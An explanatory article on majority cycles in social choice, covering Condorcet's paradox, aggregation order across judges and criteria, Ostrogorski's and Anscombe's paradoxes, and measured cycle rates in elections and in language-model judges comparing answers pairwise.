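# Majority cycles and how to break them when several judges rank options on several criteria

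## How majority cycles arise

A majority cycle is a chain of majority victories that returns to its starting point, as when most judges prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. A cycle can arise with as few as three judges and three options, even when each judge's own ranking is consistent. The judges may be voters, experts on a panel, annotators who compare a chatbot's answers, or language models. The options may be candidates, policies, research projects or anything else a group has to rank. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual judgments into a collective decision, grew largely out of this problem.

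### Condorcet's three rankings

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker, published the discovery in 1785. The usual modern version is simpler than his own. Three judges rank three options from best to worst:

- Judge 1: A, B, C
- Judge 2: B, C, A
- Judge 3: C, A, B

Comparing the options pair by pair, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) does, reveals a majority cycle. Judges 1 and 3 put A above B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Judges 1 and 2 put B above C, so B beats C by two to one. Judges 2 and 3 put C above A, so C beats A by two to one, even though A beats B and B beats C.

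The cycle arises even though no judge has made a mistake. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps (A over B, B over C, C over A), so each judge has to reject one. Judge 1 rejects C over A, judge 2 rejects A over B, and judge 3 rejects B over C. Since each judge rejects a different step, two of the three judges support each step.

The same count limits how large all three majorities in a cycle can be at once. If each of n judges supports at most two of the three steps, the steps receive at most 2n votes in total, so at least one step has the support of no more than two thirds of the judges. Three options therefore cannot form a cycle if more than two thirds of the judges agree on every pair.

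Larger groups can produce the same cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives each of the three rankings to a third of a group, and the thirds need not be exact. Schwartz points out in *Cycles and Social Choice* that the cycle can arise with any number of judges from three upwards, except four. The judges can be split into three factions, each smaller than half, so any two factions form a majority. Four judges cannot be split this way, since a faction smaller than half of four has only one member. They can still produce a cycle through four options. If their rankings are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by three votes to one.

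### Condorcet winners and the Smith set

Some terms are necessary before the examples get larger. A profile is the full list of rankings, one for each judge. The margin of x over y is the number of judges who rank x above y minus the number who rank y above x, and x beats y when this margin is positive. In Condorcet's profile all three victories have a margin of 1. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a pairwise comparison. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term a little more loosely, for an option that beats or at least ties with each of the others.)

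A Condorcet winner can lose an election, because many common voting rules never compare the options in pairs. Schwartz's example is the 1970 election for US Senator from New York. James Buckley won with the most votes but not a majority. In Schwartz's account, the Condorcet winner was the incumbent, Charles Goodell, who received the fewest votes of the three candidates. A Condorcet method is a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, so two Condorcet methods can choose different winners only when there is none.

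In those cases, a useful first step is to find the Smith set, the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. Every profile has exactly one, because if two sets have this property, one must contain the other. Otherwise, an option found only in the first would both beat and lose to an option found only in the second. When there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that option. In Condorcet's example, it contains A, B and C. Adding a fourth option that every judge ranks last would not change the Smith set, so the judges could at least discard that option.

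### From Llull to Arrow

People who ran elections came close to the problem of majority cycles long before there was a theory of it. Ramon Llull, a Majorcan philosopher, wrote three texts on church elections in the late thirteenth century. In one of them, a chapter of his novel *Blaquerna*, twenty nuns choose seven electors, who compare nine candidates for abbess in all 36 possible pairs on four criteria, including love of God and hatred of the vices. Historians disagree about how he meant to count the results. McLean and London (1992), in *Ramon Lull and the Theory of Voting*, think that he added up each candidate's votes over all the pairs, and they doubt that he knew of cycles. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001), in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*, published the first edition of what is probably the oldest of the three texts. It contains a plain instruction to give a candidate one point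 for each pairwise victory and elect the one with the most points, and they read the chapter on the nuns in the same way. Colomer (2013), in *Ramon Llull*, also sees an anticipation of Copeland's rule, the modern method that counts pairwise victories. In any case, Llull had a reason not to worry about cycles, because he was looking for the one candidate whom God judged worthiest, and if most electors always recognise the true order of merit, their majorities cannot form a cycle.

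The mathematical study of voting began in Paris in 1770, when Jean-Charles de Borda told the Royal Academy of Sciences that counting only first choices can elect the candidate whom more than half of the voters consider the worst. He proposed awarding points for every place in a ranking instead. In 1785 Condorcet found that Borda's method can fail to elect the Condorcet winner, and that there may be no Condorcet winner at all. According to McLean and London, scholars had forgotten his work by about 1820. Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, rediscovered much of it and introduced the word "cycle" in 1876, but his contemporaries ignored him. The subject became a lasting discipline only in the 1950s, through the work of Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow. Arrow's impossibility theorem extends the problem from majority voting to every rule that meets a few modest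 conditions.

### McGarvey's construction

Condorcet's example shows that majority preferences can form a cycle. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that any pattern of pairwise majorities can occur, and his proof shows how to construct ballots that produce it.

Suppose that x should beat y by a margin of 2 while every other pair stays tied. Two ballots are enough. The first has x and y on top, in that order, and the remaining options below them. The second has the remaining options on top, in reverse order, and then x and y at the bottom, with x still above y. With four options the two ballots are:

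- x, y, z, w
- w, z, x, y

Both ballots put x above y, which gives the margin of 2. They disagree on every other pair, so those margins are 0. The first ballot puts x and y above z and w. It also puts z above w. The second ballot reverses each of these rankings.

Five copies of each ballot give a margin of 10. A second victory, say of z over x, can be added with another set of ballots for that pair. Each set changes only its own pair's margin, so we can construct judges' ballots that produce any pattern of victories, including cycles.

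McGarvey's result covers which option beats which. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (Holliday, Norman and colleagues, 2022) also describes Debord's extension to the sizes of the victories. The margin of x over y is twice the number of judges who prefer x, minus the total number of judges, so the margins are all even or all odd, matching the number of judges. Any set of margins that are all even or all odd comes from some profile. For odd margins, one starts with a single ballot, subtracts its margins from the desired ones, and builds the remainder, which is now even, from McGarvey's pairs.

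The recipe uses more ballots than necessary: two for each pair of options, or n(n − 1) for n options. According to *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026), Stearns reduced this to n + 2 in 1959, and by 1964 it was known that on the order of n/log n ballots are enough for every pattern and that some patterns need that many. A very small panel cannot produce every pattern on a long list of options. Three judges can produce every pattern without ties on up to seven options, but not on eight. In *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) proved that five judges can produce every such pattern on up to twelve options, but not on 22. Small panels can still produce cycles, since Condorcet's needs only three judges.

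McGarvey's theorem shows only what can happen. His ballots are artificial, so we would need data from real judges to know how often they disagree in this way.

### Four options and 42 ballots

With four options, several cycles can overlap and the victories in them can differ in size. Holliday, Mossé and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles*, give a set of margins with both features. McGarvey's recipe, with Debord's extension, turns them into ballots:

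| Victory | Ballots with the pair on top | Ballots with the pair at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| D beats A by 12 | 6 × DABC | 6 × CBDA |
| A beats C by 10 | 5 × ACBD | 5 × DBAC |
| B beats C by 8 | 4 × BCAD | 4 × DABC |
| C beats D by 6 | 3 × CDAB | 3 × BACD |
| D beats B by 4 | 2 × DBAC | 2 × CADB |
| A beats B by 2 | 1 × ABCD | 1 × DCAB |

The margins add up to 42, and so do the ballots. Two of the rankings turn up in two places, so the 42 judges hold ten different rankings between them:

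| Ranking | DABC | DBAC | CBDA | ACBD | BCAD | CDAB | BACD | CADB | ABCD | DCAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The margins for this profile are shown below. Each number is the margin of the option on the left over the option at the top, and a minus sign means the option on the left loses.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
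| **A** | – | 2 | 10 | −12 |
| **B** | −2 | – | 8 | −4 |
| **C** | −10 | −8 | – | 6 |
| **D** | 12 | 4 | −6 | – |

The winner's votes in each pairing equal half the sum of 42 and the margin. D's margin of 12 over A therefore means that D wins by 27 votes to 15. This matches the ballots, where D ranks above A for the 10 judges who voted DABC, the 7 who voted DBAC, the 6 who voted CBDA, the 3 who voted CDAB and the one who voted DCAB. The narrowest victory is A's over B, by 22 to 20.

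Every option loses to at least one other, so there is no Condorcet winner. The victories form three cycles:

- D beats A (by 12), A beats C (by 10), C beats D (by 6).
- D beats B (by 4), B beats C (by 8), C beats D (by 6).
- D beats A (by 12), A beats B (by 2), B beats C (by 8), C beats D (by 6).

The last of these runs through all four options, so the Smith set contains all four and rules nothing out. All three cycles depend on C's victory over D, by 24 votes to 18. The other five victories fit a single ranking: D, A, B, C. Seven judges rank C immediately above D. If four of them swapped the two, D would beat C by 22 to 20 and become the Condorcet winner.

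Three judges with the rankings DABC, ABCD and CDAB would produce the same six victories. Their rankings are Condorcet's example with the pair A, B in place of a single option. In the larger profile, the six victories all differ in size, and many rules for breaking cycles depend on these sizes.

### Why someone must still choose

A group may have to choose even when its majorities form a cycle. A convent needs an abbess, and a committee that makes no decision usually leaves things as they are. But Schwartz describes every choice from a cycle as unstable under majority rule, because some majority prefers another option. In the example with 42 ballots, 27 judges prefer D to A, 23 prefer D to B, 26 prefer A to C, and 24 prefer C to D.

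In Condorcet's own example, the rankings give no reason to favour any one of the three options, because all three are in exactly the same position. Holliday and colleagues observe in their 2022 paper that a rule that treats all judges alike and all options alike has to declare a three-way tie. The 42 ballots are less symmetrical, so a rule could use the differences between the options to choose one, but someone has to decide which differences should count.

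It does not help to vote on two options at a time and hope that a winner emerges. Llull recommended such a procedure in 1299: two candidates stand up, the loser of the vote sits down, the next candidate challenges the winner, and whoever is standing at the end takes the office. It always produces a result, and where there is a cycle the result can depend on the order in which the candidates enter. With the same 42 ballots, any of the four options can win:

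| Order of entry | First vote | Second vote | Third vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, C, B, A | C beats D | B beats C | A beats B | A |
| A, D, C, B | D beats A | C beats D | B beats C | B |
| B, A, D, C | A beats B | D beats A | C beats D | C |
| A, C, B, D | A beats C | A beats B | D beats A | D |

People at such a meeting would see three majority votes and a winner, but not the cycle. The person who set the order in which the options entered the voting would have determined the winner.

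## Whether to combine the judges or the criteria first

The 42 judges each submitted a single ranking, but a panel often compares its options in several respects at once. Llull's electors had four criteria for an abbess, and annotators who compare a chatbot's answers may care about both honesty and helpfulness. Three judges with three criteria hold nine rankings between them, one for each judge on each criterion. They can turn the nine into one decision in three ways:

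- Judges first: each judge combines the criteria into an overall ranking, and the panel then combines the judges' overall rankings.
- Criteria first: the panel combines the judges' rankings on each criterion separately, and then combines the rankings that result, one for each criterion.
- Pooling: the panel treats every judge's ranking on every criterion as a separate ballot and counts all the ballots together.

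If a majority decides at every stage, the three procedures can give different results even when there are only two options.

### An example with two options

Suppose three judges compare X and Y on three criteria. Each entry in the table is the option the judge prefers on that criterion.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | X | X | Y | X |
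| **Judge 2** | X | Y | X | X |
| **Judge 3** | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| **Majority of judges** | X | Y | Y | |

Judges 1 and 2 each prefer X on two of the three criteria, and judge 3 prefers Y on all three. If the panel first combines the criteria within each judge, X wins by two judges to one. Judge 3's preference for Y then counts for no more than judge 1's narrower preference for X. If the panel first combines the judges within each criterion, Y wins on criteria 2 and 3, and so wins by two criteria to one. Pooling all nine comparisons also gives Y, by five to four.

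Pooling does not always agree with criteria first. If judge 3 preferred X on criterion 1, X would win the pooled count by five to four, without changing the other two results. Pooling can also disagree with both other methods. If judges 1 and 2 prefer X on criteria 1 and 2, and every other entry is Y, then X wins with two of the judges and on two of the criteria, but has only four of the nine comparisons. To win both ways, X needs only a bare majority of the criteria with a bare majority of the judges. With five judges and five criteria, nine of the 25 comparisons can be enough, and the share falls towards a quarter as the numbers of judges and criteria grow.

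Majority rule has a strong defence when there are two options. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is then the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, gives all votes equal weight, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. List and Pettit (2004) start from this theorem in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. The theorem does not specify what counts as a vote. In the example, the votes could be three judges, three criteria or nine comparisons, and majority rule is the only rule that meets May's conditions in each case.

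### Ostrogorski's paradox

Political scientists know the example with X and Y as Ostrogorski's paradox, with voters as the judges and issues as the criteria. Moisei Ostrogorski argued at the start of the twentieth century that a vote for a party does not show what the voter thinks about each measure in its programme, so nobody can tell whether a given measure had majority support. Rae and Daudt named the paradox after him in 1976.

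The disagreement can extend to every issue. Nermuth (1992), in *Two-stage discrete aggregation*, describes five equal groups of voters, three issues and two parties, the Reds and the Blacks. Three of the groups agree with the Reds on two issues each, and the other two agree with the Blacks on everything. Everyone votes for the party they agree with more often, so the Reds win with 60 per cent of the vote, even though 60 per cent of the voters agree with the Blacks on each issue. Nermuth also treats the groups' fifteen positions on the issues as the votes of five states, with three voters each, on a constitutional amendment. The amendment passes by three states to two, although a national referendum would reject it by nine votes to six.

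How often the two orders disagree depends on how opinions are distributed. Mbih and Valeu (2016), in *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité aux paradoxes d'Anscombe*, calculated how often the paradox occurs with three yes-or-no issues, which allow eight patterns of opinion. If every way of dividing the voters among these patterns is equally likely, the frequency rises with the number of voters towards 11/64, or about 17 per cent. They also simulated larger odd numbers of issues and conjecture a limit of 27 to 28 per cent. Real opinions are not distributed this way, so these figures do not predict the frequency for an actual panel, but the paradox clearly does not depend on a few unusual divisions of opinion.

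### How the order can create a cycle

With three options, the order can also determine whether a cycle occurs. In the next example, each judge ranks A, B and C on each criterion, and majorities again decide every pair at every stage.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | ABC | BAC | ABC | ABC |
| **Judge 2** | BCA | BCA | ABC | BCA |
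| **Judge 3** | ABC | CAB | CAB | CAB |
| **Majority of judges** | ABC | BCA | ABC | |

The right-hand column contains Condorcet's three rankings, so combining the judges first produces a cycle. The bottom row contains ABC twice and BCA once, so combining the criteria first produces the ranking ABC. Pooling all nine rankings also produces ABC, because A beats B by six to three, B beats C by seven to two, and A beats C by five to four.

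The difference comes from the pair A and C. Judge 1 ranks A above C on all three criteria, while judges 2 and 3 each rank C above A on two of the three. Under judges first, C beats A by two judges to one, although A is ahead in five of the nine rankings.

Combining the criteria first can also produce a cycle, so it is not the safer order. If we swap the rows and columns, so that judge 1 gets the rankings now under criterion 1, and so on, criteria first produces the cycle and judges first produces ABC. Pooling still gives ABC, since the nine rankings are the same.

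The 42 ballots show that pooling can produce a cycle too. Suppose they came from fourteen judges who each ranked A, B, C and D on three criteria. D tops 18 ballots: ten DABC, seven DBAC and one DCAB. If the ten DABC ballots all belong to criterion 1 and the other eight to criterion 2, then D is the first choice of most judges on each of these criteria. D therefore beats every other option under criteria first, while the pooled ballots still contain all three cycles. A panel that finds a cycle should check whether combining the rankings in another order would remove it.

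### May's experiment on cycles within one person

Under judges first, each judge has to arrive at an overall ranking, and counting criteria does not always produce one. A judge who ranks the options ABC on one criterion, BCA on another and CAB on a third gets a cycle, just as Condorcet's three judges do when their rankings are counted together.

May tested whether people do end up with cyclic preferences. In the experiment that he reported in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), 62 college students chose between three hypothetical marriage partners, x, y and z. The descriptions were arranged as follows:

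| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence** | x | y | z |
| **Beauty** | y | z | x |
| **Wealth** | z | x | y |

The students saw only two partners at a time and could not say they were indifferent. Seventeen of the 62, or 27 per cent, preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. May's explanation was that these students chose whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria.

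All seventeen of May's students whose choices formed a cycle had the one that counting criteria predicts, which is hard to put down to chance. The number of cycles alone would not be good evidence. A student who tossed a coin for each of the three questions would produce a cycle one time in four, so 62 such students would produce about fifteen or sixteen, but half of those would run the other way, from y to x, x to z and z to y. However, the choices were hypothetical, and later critics blamed the cycles on the lack of an option to express indifference. A student who finds all three partners equally attractive has to choose somehow, and may fall back on counting.

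Most of the students' preferences did not form a cycle, although counting criteria would have produced one for every student. Presumably they gave some criteria more weight than others. A student who cares about intelligence above all would rank the partners x, y, z. May's result also raises the question of whether Arrow's theorem limits a single judge with several criteria as it limits a committee.

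### The discursive dilemma

In the examples so far, an option wins overall by winning on most of the criteria. Courts often combine their criteria differently. List and Pettit describe a case from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

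| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Judge 2** | yes | no | no |
| **Judge 3** | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's contradict each other. This is the discursive dilemma, which can arise when a group votes on linked propositions. The court can avoid the contradiction by choosing whether to combine the judges or the conditions first. If it counts the judges' verdicts, the defendant is not liable. If it votes on the two conditions and applies the law to the results, the defendant is liable, even though two of the three judges disagree.

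Pigozzi (2005), in *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making*, points out a difference from Ostrogorski's paradox. The court's majorities contradict each other logically, whereas in Ostrogorski's paradox the result changes with the level at which one counts. She argues that the two problems nevertheless have a similar structure and that the same procedure should deal with both. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, makes the structure precise and finds it in Condorcet's cycle as well. In each case there is a combination of three answers that no consistent judge can give, and each judge avoids it in a different place:

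| | The impossible combination | Judge 1 rejects | Judge 2 rejects | Judge 3 rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Condorcet's rankings** | A over B, B over C, C over A | C over A | A over B | B over C |
| **X and Y** | Y on criterion 2, Y on criterion 3, X overall | Y on criterion 2 | Y on criterion 3 | X overall |
| **The contract case** | valid contract, breach, not liable | not liable | breach | valid contract |

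As in Condorcet's cycle, every answer keeps the support of two judges, so the majority accepts all three.

This could not happen if the impossible combination had only two parts, because any two majorities share at least one judge, who would have to hold both parts. Grandi proved that, for an odd number of judges, majority voting on several yes-or-no questions always gives consistent results if and only if the consistency rules can be written as bans on single answers or pairs of answers. If a rule can only be stated as a ban on a combination of three or more answers, the majority answers of some panel of consistent judges will break it.

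List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting for propositions such as those in the contract case. A rule sometimes fails to produce a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts every combination of consistent judgments, gives all judges equal weight, and decides each proposition in the same way from the judgments on that proposition alone.

### Why sums of scores do not depend on the order

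If judges give scores and the panel adds them up, the order makes no difference. Let sᵢⱼ(x) be the score that judge i gives to option x on criterion j. Adding up each judge's scores and then the judges' totals gives the same number as adding up each criterion's scores and then the criteria's totals:

Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ(x) = Σⱼ Σᵢ sᵢⱼ(x)

The nine rankings of A, B and C can serve as an example. Borda's method gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second and none for each third.

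| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| **Judge 2** | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| **Judge 3** | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total over judges** | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| **Criterion 1** | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| **Criterion 2** | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **Criterion 3** | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total over criteria** | 11 | 10 | 6 |

The same holds for averages, provided that every judge scores every option on every criterion.

The result of majority voting can depend on whether the panel combines the judges or the criteria first, because the first stage keeps only the winner of each vote and discards the margin. If the panel combines the criteria first, a judge who prefers A to C on all three criteria casts the same single vote as a judge who prefers A to C on only two. Combining the judges first instead discards the margin among judges on each criterion.

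Scores lose this advantage if the panel turns them back into rankings halfway. Suppose it ranks the options by each judge's total and again awards two, one and no points, with tied options sharing their points. A then wins with 4 points to B's 3 and C's 2. If the panel does the same with each criterion's total, B wins with 4 points to A's 3.5 and C's 1.5. The original scores are the same in both cases, and only the re-ranking changes the winner.

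Rounding has the same effect. In Nermuth's example, two students sit four exams in each of five subjects, with 1 as the best grade. The university averages and rounds the grades in each subject, then averages and rounds the five subject grades. The first student has six 1s, ten 2s and four 3s, and receives an overall 1. The second has much better grades, with thirteen 1s, five 2s and two 3s, but receives an overall 2. If the university averaged all twenty grades at once, the first student's average of 1.9 would round to 2 and the second's 1.45 would round to 1.

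Nermuth considered rules for such coarse grades or votes that respect unanimity, treat all entries within a group alike and never lower the result when an entry rises. He proved that, for a choice between X and Y, the only such rules whose result never depends on the grouping give one option a veto. For example, Y wins unless every judge prefers X on every criterion. Few panels would want to decide that way. A panel can instead pool its rankings, keep unrounded scores until the end, or choose whether to combine the judges or the criteria first and justify that choice.

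### Expertise, accountability and weights

Criteria first works better when the judges know about different things. A panel comparing medical treatments may include a toxicologist and a health economist, and there is little reason to ask the economist about side effects. Criteria first lets each criterion have its own judges, whereas judges first requires every judge to assess every criterion, so some judges' overall rankings rest partly on guesses. If each criterion has only one expert, the order makes no difference, but the experts' rankings can still form a cycle.

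Accountability can be a reason for either order. A judge who submits an overall ranking can be asked to defend it, and a majority of such judgments supports the result. However, the judges who prefer X may disagree about why it is better. Criteria first gives the panel reasons it can publish, such as that Y was better on criteria 2 and 3, and a court that must explain its decisions may value this more than agreement about the verdict. But most of the judges may disagree with the decision. They may even be outvoted on most of the criteria, like the three Red groups in Nermuth's example, who lose on two issues out of three. This is Anscombe's paradox, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976. Mbih and Valeu found it much rarer than Ostrogorski's, at about 3 per cent for three issues and many voters under the same assumption.

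The order also affects who decides how much each criterion matters. Judges first lets each judge use their own weights, while criteria first needs one set of weights for the whole panel. This can change the result even when the panel adds up scores. Suppose one judge cares only about honesty and finds X more honest but Y more helpful, while another cares only about helpfulness and finds X more helpful but Y more honest. Both prefer X overall. But they disagree on each criterion, so if the gaps between their scores are equal, criteria first ends in a tie, because it ignores which criterion each judge cares about. In *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe’s Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer study voters who each have their own weights for the issues. They note that a proposal built from the majority view on each issue can fail to win majority support as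 a whole.

Judges who want common weights for the criteria can agree on them through discussion or combine their individual weights. Mohammadi, Tamburri and Rezaei (2023), in *Unveiling and Unraveling Aggregation and Dispersion Fallacies in Group MCDM*, recommend discussion when agreement is possible, and combining weights when it is not or when there are too many participants, such as the citizens of a town. They also argue that it is a mistake to combine weights with the arithmetic mean, the usual method, because only the ratios between weights are meaningful. If one judge considers honesty nine times as important as helpfulness (0.9 and 0.1) and another considers them equally important (0.5 and 0.5), the arithmetic mean gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a ratio of 7 to 3. They would instead take the geometric mean of the judges' weights for each criterion and rescale the results to add up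 to one. This gives 0.75 and 0.25, so honesty counts three times as much as helpfulness, which is a third of the first judge's ratio and three times the second's.

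## How often cycles occur and how to tell a real one from noise

A panel that finds a cycle needs to know whether it reflects a real disagreement among the judges or just a few doubtful answers. Three judges who rank three options at random produce a cycle about once in eighteen attempts, so one cycle on a small panel is weak evidence that the judges really disagree in this way.

### Random rankings

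If three judges each pick one of the six rankings of A, B and C at random, the chance of a cycle is one in eighteen, or 5.6 per cent. There are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles. A cycle occurs only when each judge holds a different one of Condorcet's rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, or a different one of the reverse rankings CBA, ACB and BAC. Each set of three rankings can be assigned to the judges in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles contain a cycle.

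As the number of judges grows, the rate of cycles rises towards 8.8 per cent. If the three majorities were independent coin tosses, the rate would be 25 per cent, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. The actual rate is lower because every judge has a consistent ranking. Take two steps of a cycle, A over B and B over C. Only judges with the ranking ABC accept both, and only those with CBA reject both. Judges with any of the other four rankings accept one step and reject the other, so a larger majority for one step tends to go with a smaller majority for the next. With many judges, the margins of any two steps have a correlation of −1/3, and the probability of a cycle is 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or about 0.088.

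Longer lists of options make it less likely that one option beats all the others:

| Options | Probability of no Condorcet winner, with many judges |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 25.1% |
| 6 | 31.5% |
| 10 | 48.9% |

The probability of a cycle approaches 100 per cent as the number of options grows, although any given three options form a cycle only 8.8 per cent of the time.

### Why the shape of disagreement matters

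The random model assumes that all rankings are equally common. Every pair is then tied on average, and chance alone decides the winner. A slight lean towards one ranking can change this when there are many judges. Suppose 20 per cent of a large population rank the options ABC, and 16 per cent hold each of the other five rankings. Then 52 per cent prefer A to B, and the same share prefer B to C and A to C. Among 10,000 judges drawn at random from this population, each majority has an expected margin of 400 votes, four times its standard deviation of about 100, so a cycle would be very rare.

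A different lean can make cycles more likely. If ABC, BCA and CAB each had 20 per cent and the other three rankings shared the rest equally, a panel of 10,000 would almost certainly produce a cycle. The random model therefore cannot predict how often real groups produce cycles.

Cycles cannot occur if the options lie along one line, such as from left to right, and preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each judge likes options less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. With two or more dimensions, cycles can occur even if judges prefer options closer to their favourite. Suppose three judges must decide how much to spend on each of two programmes. Each judge's ideal pair of amounts is a point on a plane, and each prefers proposals closer to their own point. If the three points form a triangle, a majority can improve on any proposal. No proposal lies on all three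 sides of the triangle, so it can always be moved straight towards a side it is not on. This brings it closer to the two judges at the ends of that side, and they outvote the third.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, including points that every judge dislikes. His theorem assumes that every point in a space of two or more dimensions is a possible option, that judges prefer points closer to their ideals, and that no point is unbeaten under majority rule. In the example, the two judges would also accept a move across the line through their ideal points, almost to the mirror image of the old proposal, so successive votes can carry the proposal far outside the triangle. Norman Schofield proved a version for other smooth preferences in 1978, provided there are enough dimensions. Unbeaten points are rare. With an odd number of judges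 whose ideal points all differ, an unbeaten point must be one judge's ideal point, and the other judges' ideal points must pair off in exactly opposite directions from it.

McKelvey's theorem applies when judges can always propose another option. Voters usually choose from a short, fixed list, and when the options are a few points on a plane, one of them often beats each of the others. A committee that keeps amending a budget is closer to the theorem's conditions than an electorate choosing among five parties.

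### Cycles in elections

Elections with a fixed list of options have produced very few cycles. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries, in which respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, allowing ties and placing unrated options last, and compared every pair of options. All 212 parliamentary elections and 40 of the 41 presidential elections had a Condorcet winner. The exception was Peru's 2011 presidential election. Only five of the 8,099 sets of three options (0.06 per cent) formed a cycle.

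Even the Peruvian cycle may have resulted from who happened to answer the survey. It disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella gave more weight to groups of voters that the survey had under-represented. But weights were available for only some of the elections, and weighting did not always remove cycles. For Croatia's 2007 election, weighting produced cycles in 11 per cent of simulated repetitions of the survey.

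Their data also show why the random model fails. If voters ranked at random, each party would be equally likely to take every place in a ranking. A statistical test rejected this for 1,422 of 1,429 parties and candidates. Voters mostly gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on the left-right scale, and they seldom ranked the middle party of three last. However, describing the ratings took three underlying dimensions in 49 per cent of the elections and two in another 34 per cent. Cycles were still rare, so disagreement on several dimensions does not by itself make a cycle likely on a short list.

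Ranked ballots give more direct evidence than ratings. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected 182 elections in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. Only one lacked a Condorcet winner, the 2021 election for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis city council. Their count of the ballots for the last three candidates gives a cycle:

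- Arab beats Gordon by 225 votes.
- Gordon beats Worlobah by 73 votes.
- Worlobah beats Arab by 19 votes.

Worlobah won the seat under the city's rule, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes.

Researchers at the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy analysed about 4,000 ranked-ballot elections in 2024–25, including about 2,000 political elections in the United States, Australia and Scotland. They found that Condorcet methods and the elimination rule used in Minneapolis almost always choose the same winner. This is only indirect evidence about cycles, because two rules can choose the same winner even when there is a cycle.

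Cycles almost never occur in elections, but they may be more common in other panels. Parties compete along familiar lines of conflict, and voters know where they stand. Experts who compare research proposals, or annotators who compare a chatbot's answers, may not have a shared scale like this.

### Cycles within a single language model

A language model that compares options two at a time can produce a cycle on its own, as May's students did. If a coin toss decided each comparison, 25 per cent of triples (sets of three options) would form cycles on average, but actual rates are usually much lower. In *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026), JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer, compared every pair in a set of 80 survey responses. It produced cycles in 639 of 82,160 triples, or 0.8 per cent. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar,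 2026), four models compared eight summaries of each of 30 news articles for coherence, and between 0.8 and 4.1 per cent of triples formed cycles.

Even a low rate of cycles per triple can affect many decisions. Eight summaries contain 56 triples, and Gupta and Kumar found at least one cycle for a third to a half of the articles. For one model judging fluency, the share reached two thirds. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o compared ten answers to each question and produced a cycle for 64 per cent of a set of programming problems and 38 per cent of a set of mathematics problems. Ten answers contain 120 triples, so if cycles were independent of each other, a rate of less than 1 per cent per triple, close to JEV's 0.8 per cent, would be enough to put a cycle in 64 per cent of the sets. Any report of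 cycle rates should therefore include the number of options.

Cycles are more common when the options are close in quality. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4 Turbo compare three models' responses to many instructions. Its preferences were inconsistent for 4 per cent of the instructions when the models differed clearly in ability, and for 8.5 per cent when all three were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was inconsistent for 21 to 23 per cent in every case, not far from the rate expected from coin tosses.

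Much of this inconsistency comes from the order in which the judge sees the options. Denney and DiGiuseppe found that swapping the two answers changed 37 per cent of JEV's least certain verdicts but almost none of its most certain ones. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) had six small models compare texts from two collections, showed them every pair in both orders, and counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. After this correction, the rate of strict cycles was 0.0 per cent for every model on both collections. In most of the remaining inconsistencies, a judge treated A and B as equal and B and C as equal, but preferred A to C. That can be reasonable if each difference is too small to notice on its own but the two together are noticeable.

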